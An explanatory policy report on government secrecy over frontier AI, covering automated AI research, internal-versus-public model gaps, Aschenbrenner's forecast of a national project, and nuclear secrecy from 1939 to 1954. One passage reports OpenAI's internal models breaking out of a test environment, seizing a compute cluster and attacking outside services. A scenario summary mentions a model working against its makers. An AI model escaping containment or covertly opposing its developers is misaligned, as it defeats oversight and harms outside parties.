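# National Security Pressure for Secrecy over Frontier AI as AI Research Is Automated

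## What government secrecy over frontier AI would mean, and why automated research raises the question

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use those models to do part of their own research. The models write code, run experiments and work out why training runs fail. This is called automated AI research, though people still direct it. Lab staff often work with an internal model that the public cannot use and that may be stronger than anything the lab sells. A lab would normally sell a model that halved the time needed to build the next one. But its government would have to decide whether it wanted the model sold, because the buyers could include companies and armed forces in rival states.

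The United States has not settled on an answer. Since 2025 its policy has been to spread American AI commercially, at home and abroad, but in June 2026 it issued an export order against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

"Secrecy" can mean three different things here. A government can impose a release restriction, which delays a model's release or limits who may use it. It can impose a security mandate, which requires a lab to protect its models and research against theft or sabotage. The main thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A government can also keep the research itself secret, including its methods, its results and perhaps its existence. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a lab can sell a model worldwide while heavily guarding its weights or publishing nothing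 about how it trained the model. Only the release restriction directly slows diffusion, the spread of AI products to businesses, the public and foreign buyers. It also widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability, or in months, between a lab's best internal model and the best model anyone can buy.

### Five premises

The case for expecting governments to push for secrecy needs all of the following to be true.

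1. Automated AI research makes the best model a strategic asset.
2. Selling that model, or losing it to thieves, helps rivals catch up.
3. Governments notice that the model exists and what it can do.
4. They have the means to restrict it.
5. They prefer restriction to the gains from sale.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, gives the reasoning behind premise 1. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A model that does their work improves the next model, so the leading lab extends its lead. The report adds that a lab in that position may cut back its public releases for competitive reasons. This makes government secrecy harder to identify, because from outside, a model that a company withholds by choice looks much like one it withholds at a government's request. Nuclear physics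 between 1939 and 1954 provides a test of premise 1, because governments did come to see research in that field as a strategic asset. Calculating the effect of a delayed release is one way to test how large the advantage is.

Premise 2 covers both theft and sale. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, called internal models the "crown jewels" that America's adversaries want to steal. Sale works more slowly. A competitor can buy access, collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation, or it can use the model for its own research. The theft part of the premise depends on how well labs can guard their research. Withholding an American model from sale gains little if a rival already has something nearly as good, so the sale part depends on how China's open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, compare with American ones.

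The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) reviewed American and European rules enacted or proposed by the end of 2025. They concluded that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how a company uses them. Under one proposed federal bill, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system. Officials therefore depend heavily on what the labs tell them, which makes the labs' own requests to government relevant to this premise. This also means that a government will tend to act when a system is released, because it can first examine the system well then, and that a lab can delay government action by not releasing.

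The June 2026 export order and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 test premise 4, the means. The 1970s disputes over cryptography, in which US officials tried to hold back the work of civilian researchers, also test it.

Premise 5 looks the most doubtful, since fear of China is compatible with both secrecy and open sale. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a slowdown, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A government that accepts this argument for speed could sell everything its labs make, or it could stop selling and race in private. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, takes the risks of automated research seriously but recommends something close to the opposite of secrecy. If such research crosses a danger threshold, IFP wants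 labs to move people and computing power out of it and into safety work and wider diffusion. It also wants common security guidelines for model weights, with a prototype in a government facility. So a person can accept premises 1 and 2 and still want guarded weights and open sale. An administration's preference could change through securitisation, the political scientists' term for treating an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures and a narrow circle of decision makers. US policy since 2025 is the main test of premise 5, though the people proposing a state-run project would choose the opposite policy.

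### From voluntary review to a government project

The forms that secrecy could take run roughly from light to heavy, ranked by how far the state's control reaches into the lab's work.

| Form | What the government does | Who loses access, and to what |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Asks labs to submit models for testing before release | Everyone outside the lab, to the model, while the tests last |
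| Access list | Asks or orders a lab to serve only approved users, such as trusted partners, organisations that get a model before general release | Everyone off the list, to the model |
| Export order | Forbids supply to foreigners; under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it | Foreign customers, and possibly the lab's own foreign staff, to the model |
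| Security mandate | Requires the lab to protect weights and research against theft and sabotage | Outsiders and some staff, to the weights and methods; sales can continue |
| Classification | Marks information as secret by law, so that only cleared people may see it | Everyone without clearance, to the research and perhaps the model |
| Government AI project | Runs or directs the development of the most advanced AI itself, on the pattern of the Manhattan Project | Nearly everyone, to nearly everything |

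A customer would rank these forms differently. An export order would hurt a bank in Frankfurt far more than a security mandate, which the bank might never notice. The forms also differ in how easily a government can undo them. Officials can lift an access list in a day, but classification brings clearances, separate buildings and staff who cannot discuss their work, all of which tend to remain.

Some of the heavier forms of secrecy also appear in proposals aimed at safety. Stix and colleagues proposed that labs limit access to their strongest internal systems to people who need it, and potentially require security clearance. They also proposed that labs share information about those systems with cleared staff and relevant agencies, and suggested that the government might offer energy and better security in return.

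### How far labs have automated their research

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using agents (models that work through a task on their own) heavily enough to log 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

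These figures measure use rather than progress. OpenAI also found that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and that very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. On 17 September the company published a finer measure. It split the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each its model Claude did. According to Globaia, a group that charts global trends, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March, meaning that it took a high-level request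 and did most of the task, with a person approving the result. Claude fully automated none of the work. Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings, which exactly matched a staff member's rating 59% of the time, while two staff members matched each other only 35% of the time.

None of this shows that better models are arriving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether they are. It studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, does not explain the change. METR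 tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other labs' models. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions, which no government had ordered, give premise 2 some support, but that support is weak because companies guard know-how for ordinary commercial reasons.

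Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed, which matters for premise 3. Its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly twice the pace of progress before AI contributed much to research. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". By early November it was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it.

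Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also estimated how much research labour would have to speed up to produce a doubling. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms. If only the algorithmic improvements have sped up, they must be arriving two to three times as fast to produce the doubling. Finding them takes labour and computing power for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and after allowing for that, Cotra estimates that labour must speed up about ten times.

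Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models, which fits. But METR (2026) guessed in a July note on the same question that a speedup of about 3.5 times for researchers would double the overall pace. Self-reports are also weak evidence. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but put the gain in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times.

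Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, saw no such acceleration over the summer. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In data collected on 1 September 2026, the best score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering) came out. Before then, it rose 6 points a year. No further acceleration is clear in the data. Claude Fable 5 set the last record in June, and no model in the data from July or August beat it.

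Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version of the index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the top end of Epoch's version. Todd would watch Anthropic's version more closely, because coding agents are what would start a feedback loop.

Another part of the difference may come from which models each organization had access to. Epoch's trend follows models by their release dates, while METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. If the gap between internal and public models is growing, an index of public models will miss some of the acceleration, and it will miss more the longer labs hold models back.

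The summer data are also out of date. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on Epoch's index by November, while September's trend line projected about 168. Epoch rescales the index as it adds models, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, and one high score is not enough to establish a new trend.

### Internal models ahead of public ones

The gap between internal and public models is easier to establish than the speedup. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-5 but held back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney noted that the public would wait months for that model.

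OpenAI provided the clearest case from autumn 2026 of a company having a more powerful model than any it had released. It released GPT-6 Astra, its best public model, on 3 September. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed on 8 September that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous questions in mathematics.

Astra had itself recently been an internal model. On 7 August, almost four weeks before anyone could buy it, OpenAI restricted it to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities.

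According to Globaia, METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace was higher than the one Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR could include newer models not yet released.

The outside world learned of the proof because OpenAI chose to announce it, and of Anthropic's October models because Anthropic gave METR access. But it had learned about OpenAI's internal models in July because, as IFP recounts, several instances of them broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

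## The forecast of a government AI project and the proposals for one

A government that ran the most advanced AI research itself could learn what the labs had built without waiting for announcements or accidents. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future AI, predicted that the US government would be running this research by 2027 or 2028. He made the prediction in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, mainly in the chapter *The Project*. He presents it primarily as a forecast, though he also thinks a government project is the least bad option.

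### From weak lab security to a national project

The argument starts with the theft of a lab's model weights and of what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a lab get a better model out of the same computing power. He estimates that advances in these methods make the same computing power go about 3.2 times as far each year, or half an order of magnitude. At that rate, a lab that kept its methods to itself would in effect have a computing cluster 10 times the size of its rival's after two years and 100 times after four. He also estimates that US controls on chip exports raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, an advantage that one year of leaked methods would cancel.

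In 2024 the weights mattered less, because a stolen GPT-4 would have been little use to China without knowledge of how it was made. Aschenbrenner expected this to change once a model could do AI research. A rival that stole such a model could immediately use it to develop the next one, and America's lead would disappear even if the rival had been far behind. The rival would still need enough chips and electricity to run many copies, but Aschenbrenner thought China might be able to produce more of both than the United States.

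Aschenbrenner had some evidence that security was poor. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would keep out North Korea and level 4 would give a lab some chance against the most capable states. A Google employee had stolen AI code by pasting it into a notes app and exporting the notes as PDFs. Aschenbrenner thought labs could improve by copying the methods of trading firms, some of which protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thought this would stop ordinary industrial spying but not a state that had made the labs its top target. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still take the weights even after a private crash programme. The expert thought that getting the odds below 10% would require more or less a government project. Governments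 can vet staff intensively, imprison people for leaks and guard a data centre like a military base.

Competition also discourages labs from adopting strict security. If it slowed one lab's research by a hypothetical 10%, competitors would gain, although the country would be better off if every lab accepted the delay and kept its secrets. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, agrees that AI companies are a long way from stopping state attackers, but predicts that security good enough to do so would slow research a lot. If so, the project would lose some of the lead it was meant to protect.

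Theft alone would justify only a security mandate. Aschenbrenner forecasts a state project because he believes officials will come to see advanced AI as a weapon. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of months could decide a war. He does not believe a government that understood this would leave such a system under the sole command of a company's chief executive.

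Officials did not see AI this way in 2024, so Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on something changing their minds. He compares this change to the responses to Covid and the atomic bomb. In early 2020, American leaders went from near-indifference to lockdowns and trillions of dollars of spending within weeks. Before the Manhattan Project, many physicists dismissed Leo Szilard's warnings about a bomb until experiments convinced them, and the government was convinced after the scientists were. With AI, the shock might be a model that helped a novice make a bioweapon or hacked critical systems on its own. Aschenbrenner thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs would be a major factor.

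He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He suggests a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, which would not have to involve nationalisation. The labs would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. They would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Once the initial danger had passed, companies would turn to civilian products, as Boeing built the 707 airliner after its work on bombers. This version combines a security mandate with secret research and temporary restrictions on sale.

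### Secrecy in "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. It also describes heavy secrecy, but the secrecy comes about differently. A fictional American lab called OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. In January 2027 the company decides not to release its newest model, Agent-2. It cites the model's dangers, but mostly it wants to use the model for its own research. Only a small group inside the company and a few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do.

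Chinese spies steal the weights the next month. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Officials discuss nationalising the company but put off the decision. In July OpenBrain starts selling a smaller, cheaper model and keeps its best one for research. The government gets a formal share in running the lab only in October, after a whistleblower leaks evidence that a later model may be working against its makers. Officials and company managers then form a joint oversight committee.

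In this scenario, the company starts the secrecy for its own reasons, a theft then brings in the security services, and state control comes last and remains partial. The scenario is fiction, not evidence, but it shows how a country could end up with secret research and a wide gap between internal and public models without anyone deciding to launch a government project. It also fits what was visible by autumn 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's forecast, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models ahead of their public ones.

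### The commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel that advises Congress, proposed a government AI project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). All 12 members of the panel voted for the report.

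The commission defined AGI loosely. Its definition covered systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain, but added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds". A system that only matched people would meet the first half of the definition and fail the second, so nobody could say with confidence when a programme to build AGI first had succeeded.

The commission listed two specific actions. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. DX is the higher of two priority levels the US government can attach to its orders, and a supplier must fill DX orders before commercial orders and lower-rated defence orders. The project's contractors could therefore receive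 chips and power equipment before other buyers.

The commission cited the Manhattan Project as a model for funding and urgency, but neither action it listed would make anything secret, merge labs or stop anyone from selling a model. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, described it in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) as "contract vehicles with AI companies" and left the design to the executive branch. Tong also noted in the Reuters report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission had given no specific investment strategies.

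The USCC's evidence for a race to AGI was thin. The supporting chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes heavy Chinese spending on AI and a 2017 plan to lead the world in it by 2030. But according to its key findings, the United States leads in AI models, computing power and, with its allies, advanced chips, and China's results are mixed. None of the findings mentions a Chinese project to build AGI. This is evidence that China wants to lead in AI, which is a weaker claim than that it is racing towards AGI.

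Kuiken's own argument did not depend on such evidence. He told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and should not count on its intelligence agencies for a warning. This is a sensible reason to watch China closely but a weaker reason for a crash programme, because a government could say the same about any rival and any technology. The commission said something similar about quantum computing a year later. In USCC's *2025 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025), it presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and was probably hiding its most advanced work.

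Commissioners took the AGI proposal to lawmakers in early 2025, when Congress was mostly occupied with a budget bill. The commission then left it out of the public items among its ten key recommendations for 2025, but one recommendation, on technology competition with China, was classified and may have included it. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) shows that Kuiken was the commission's vice chair by November 2026. Yet the AI proposals described in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a news summary of that report, did not include an AGI project. One called for independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in sensitive settings. Another would make exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs.

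A joint report by House committees in November 2026 warned that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete with China's on price and performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". An American open-weight model would be close to the opposite of a secret state project.

### The Genesis Mission

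On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). Officials also compared the effort's scale to that of the Apollo programme, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

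The mission's purpose is to use AI for science. The Energy Department must build a computing platform that combines its national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services and the government's large collections of scientific data. Researchers will use the platform to train models for particular scientific fields and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in areas such as fusion energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

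Some of this resembles the Manhattan Project. The national laboratories that will run much of the mission grew out of the wartime effort. The government is again bringing companies and universities together around a national goal with tight deadlines. The platform must meet federal security standards and any applicable classification rules, and the department must vet its users.

The differences matter more for secrecy. The Manhattan Project had one product, a bomb, and the government owned it. The Genesis Mission has dozens of scientific goals, and the order calls for clear rules on how companies may own and commercialise its results. The order also requires the department to include publications in its yearly report of results, and encourages scientific cooperation with other countries. It provides no money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

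The order gives the government no control over the labs' own models. Companies take part through agreements, and the security rules apply to what they do on the platform. The order does not require OpenAI or Anthropic to delay releases, protect their model weights or tell officials what they have built. A later administration might still find the platform useful for a real government AI project, since the platform would already have computers, vetted users and standard contracts in one place. The administration would need new powers over the labs, or their consent, to get the frontier models.

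### Objections to a project, and replies

Most technologies that armies depend on never had a Manhattan Project, which counts against Aschenbrenner's claim that a government AI project is inevitable. Governments buy steel, electricity and computers from private companies and keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular aircraft. If AI is a general input of this kind, the Pentagon can protect its own applications and let the labs sell their models to everyone else.

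The reply is that AI has a hard step worth guarding. Training a frontier model is expensive, and whoever steals the weights avoids that cost. Uranium enrichment is a similar bottleneck for nuclear weapons, while electricity has none. The dispute therefore depends on how much more work it takes to put a stolen model to dangerous use. Many weapons may require a lot more, including factories, test data and military knowledge. AI research requires much less, because the likely recipient is another AI lab that already has engineers and computers. Automated research therefore supports Aschenbrenner's case more strongly than the usual arguments about AI weapons do. But it supports guarding the weights, which a government can require without running the lab.

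Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the idea of a national programme but object to using the Manhattan Project as its model. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They point out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or around $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was classified, military and aimed at a single use, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. They think AGI will also have many uses, so the country that applies it most widely will gain most. Secrecy would slow its adoption and could reduce public trust, as the association with weapons did for nuclear power.

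Their programme would fund research on security, because models that cost as much as $100 billion to train would be national assets in need of protection from theft. But they oppose keeping the knowledge itself secret, because they think it has already spread too far since 2017 for secrecy to work. Their position is close to that of the Institute for Progress, which combines guarded weights with wide use.

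Both sides start from a worry about China's ability to build. Chessen and Martell note that China plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and adds to its power generation five times as fast as the United States. They conclude that America could lose a Manhattan-style race that comes down to scale. Aschenbrenner also expects China to be good at building, but concludes that America must protect the algorithmic secrets that can offset this strength. His conclusion follows only if rivals take years to learn those secrets. If they rediscover or copy them within months, wide use of AI is the more durable advantage.

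Aschenbrenner thinks civilian uses can wait until the dangerous period is over. Delaying them for a year or two would be reasonable if a lead of a few months were decisive. But he gives no test for when the period would end, and the loss would be large if it kept being extended.

A different objection is that a project would invite attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would try to stop the United States from building a system that might give it permanent dominance. Rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. A national project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres and power supplies, and would draw well-known researchers to one place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a standoff, which they call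 mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power holds back because the others can sabotage it.

Aschenbrenner's essays contain a partial answer. He too expects attacks on the data centres, but he counts this as a reason for a government project, because companies cannot defend themselves against a foreign military. Private labs' data centres are also large and easy to find, and a rival that feared superintelligence would have reason to attack them whether or not a government owned them. An official project adds a declaration of intent, which could persuade a rival that time is short. The project might also make an attack more dangerous for the attacker, since striking a government site is closer to an act of war. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and nobody has tested it.

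*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the forecast as "performative", meaning that it helps to create the dangerous world it claims only to describe. The essay relies on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to deal with the great threats of the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of the security of humanity as a whole. The criticism applies the securitisation argument to a forecast. Officials who keep hearing that AI is a matter of national survival may start to treat it as one, and so may their counterparts in Beijing.

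Aschenbrenner answers that if a project is inevitable, it is better to start early, with time to fix security and brief officials. This assumes that a project is inevitable, which is the point in dispute. The record since 2024 gives the charge only modest support so far. The language did spread to a congressional commission and then to a presidential order, though neither text shows that Aschenbrenner was the source. The commission asked for contracts and the order set up a science platform, so American officials adopted the comparison but not the secrecy. The effect on China is harder to judge. Chinese leaders could respond to American talk of a race by racing, even if the United States never built anything.

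### The forecast against events to December 2026

The period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast began only in late 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, so the forecast has not failed, but enough has happened to check its premises.

Aschenbrenner's premise about AI capability has held up well. Kannegieter wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024) that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI would beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI research has not yet been fully automated, but OpenAI's target date for that, March 2028, is within the period Aschenbrenner forecast.

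The premise that labs cannot keep their secrets has mixed support. Aschenbrenner wrote in mid-2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses told a House committee in June 2026 that decades of technology theft had strengthened China. But the House Homeland Security Committee traced much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Secure buildings and vetted staff would not stop a rival from distilling a commercially available model.

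The same committee found that Chinese open-weight models perform close to the frontier. Aschenbrenner had expected open models to fall a couple of years behind as labs stopped publishing their methods. He could attribute the smaller gap to leaks, which may explain some of it, but a project that started in 2027 would still have a much smaller lead to protect than he had in mind.

Officials have also begun to treat AI as a security problem, as he predicted. The clearest sign is the June 2026 export order against two of Anthropic's models. The July break-out by OpenAI's models was something like the demonstration he had described, but the US government did not respond with a Covid-style mobilisation, and in September the Treasury Secretary was still rejecting a slowdown.

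The last premise, that officials who see the danger will conclude they need a project, looks weakest. The export order showed that the government could restrict a model without taking over the company that made it. Such measures reduce the need for a project, at least while officials believe they work. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be surprising if it were about to be absorbed into a national consortium.

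Aschenbrenner wrote that the project could take many forms and might look like ordinary defence contracting. If any large government contract with a lab counts as the project, his forecast is almost certain to come true but implies little about secrecy. His more specific predictions are easier to check. He expected that by the end of 2028 the leading labs would have merged into one effort and their core researchers would be working at a secure site.

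## Nuclear physics, 1939 to 1954: how a field of research became secret

Nuclear researchers started the secrecy in their field themselves, before they moved to guarded sites during the Manhattan Project. The US government took control of this secrecy in stages. By 1946 federal law restricted almost all knowledge of atomic energy, including discoveries that no official had seen.

### The physicists' failed pact

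In January 1939 news reached New York that two German chemists had split the uranium atom, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in contact with physicists at Columbia University, realized that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. He asked his colleagues to keep their fission work secret. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history of the episode, reports that Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

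On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. Their correspondence shows how tentative this first appeal was. Szilard warned of extremely dangerous bombs, but said only that he would cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Weeks passed without a cable. Fermi also wrote to Paris but did not mention secrecy. In March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

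The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold the papers. On 31 March their ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

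The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work. A second cable gave Joliot-Curie's decision to publish. Weart reports several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the private papers to reach Germany anyway. Later in April Joliot-Curie told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. An agreement among American AI labs would face the same difficulty if Chinese labs kept publishing.

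On 22 April the French team published its estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and some of them wrote to the British and German governments, which began to support nuclear research. Publication therefore alerted governments to the importance of the field, as well as informing rival scientists.

### Censorship by physicists, then by the Army

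The US government was slower to take an interest. At a meeting of its uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, without government involvement.

Some physicists had already begun withholding results. In February, Szilard had withheld a paper on the design of nuclear reactors. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, but gave way when a senior Columbia physicist asked him to. German scientists got the same measurement wrong later that year, so they turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

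This is the best evidence from the period that withholding research can slow a rival. But the effect depended on a German mistake, and Weart claims only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The physicists hid one measurement, but the possibility of a bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery of fission.

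In June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step towards making plutonium. The Berkeley physicists had not seen the connection with fission, and other physicists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send papers on fission to his committee, which would clear the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a few researchers. The committee would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates, so the physicists who wrote them would keep the credit. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, about 18 months before the United States entered the war.

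Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, but by now France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months before. Breit also had an advantage that nobody has in AI, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal editor's office.

The government's role grew from that summer, when a new official body, run mostly by civilian scientists, took over the uranium work. It required security clearances and told people only what they needed to know for their own tasks, a practice known as compartmentalisation. In *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, Quist finds that the scientists, and not the Army as many people assume, adopted this practice first, to convince the armed forces that they could keep secrets.

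The Army took charge in June 1942 and applied the practice strictly, including to employees of private companies and universities. The practice kept the project secret from most of the government, but it slowed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to a nuclear accident at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Limits on access could slow AI research in a similar way. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes reported rules under which a lab's own employees would have limited access to a model during a 30-day government review. A lab that used the model for research would be able to use it much less during that time.

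### Information that is born secret

After the war Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. The first draft of what became the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only technical information, but legislators found it hard to distinguish the two. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control, and the law of 1 August 1946 restricted both.

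The law gave a civilian commission control of atomic energy and created a category of information called Restricted Data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power.

The law restricts any information that fits the definition of Restricted Data from the moment someone discovers it, whereas other information usually becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified". The rule applies even if the government neither owns the information nor paid for the research. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have created Restricted Data, and might lack the clearance to possess it. The idea came from the wartime Manhattan Project, which had treated all atomic-energy information as born classified, as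 Quist also notes.

In practice, officials still decide whether privately produced information is Restricted Data. Rules from 1998 require the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary to make that determination personally and in writing. The first such decision came in 2001 and concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

The Atomic Energy Commission often got what it wanted just by asking. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on uranium-enrichment centrifuges when the commission asked them to.

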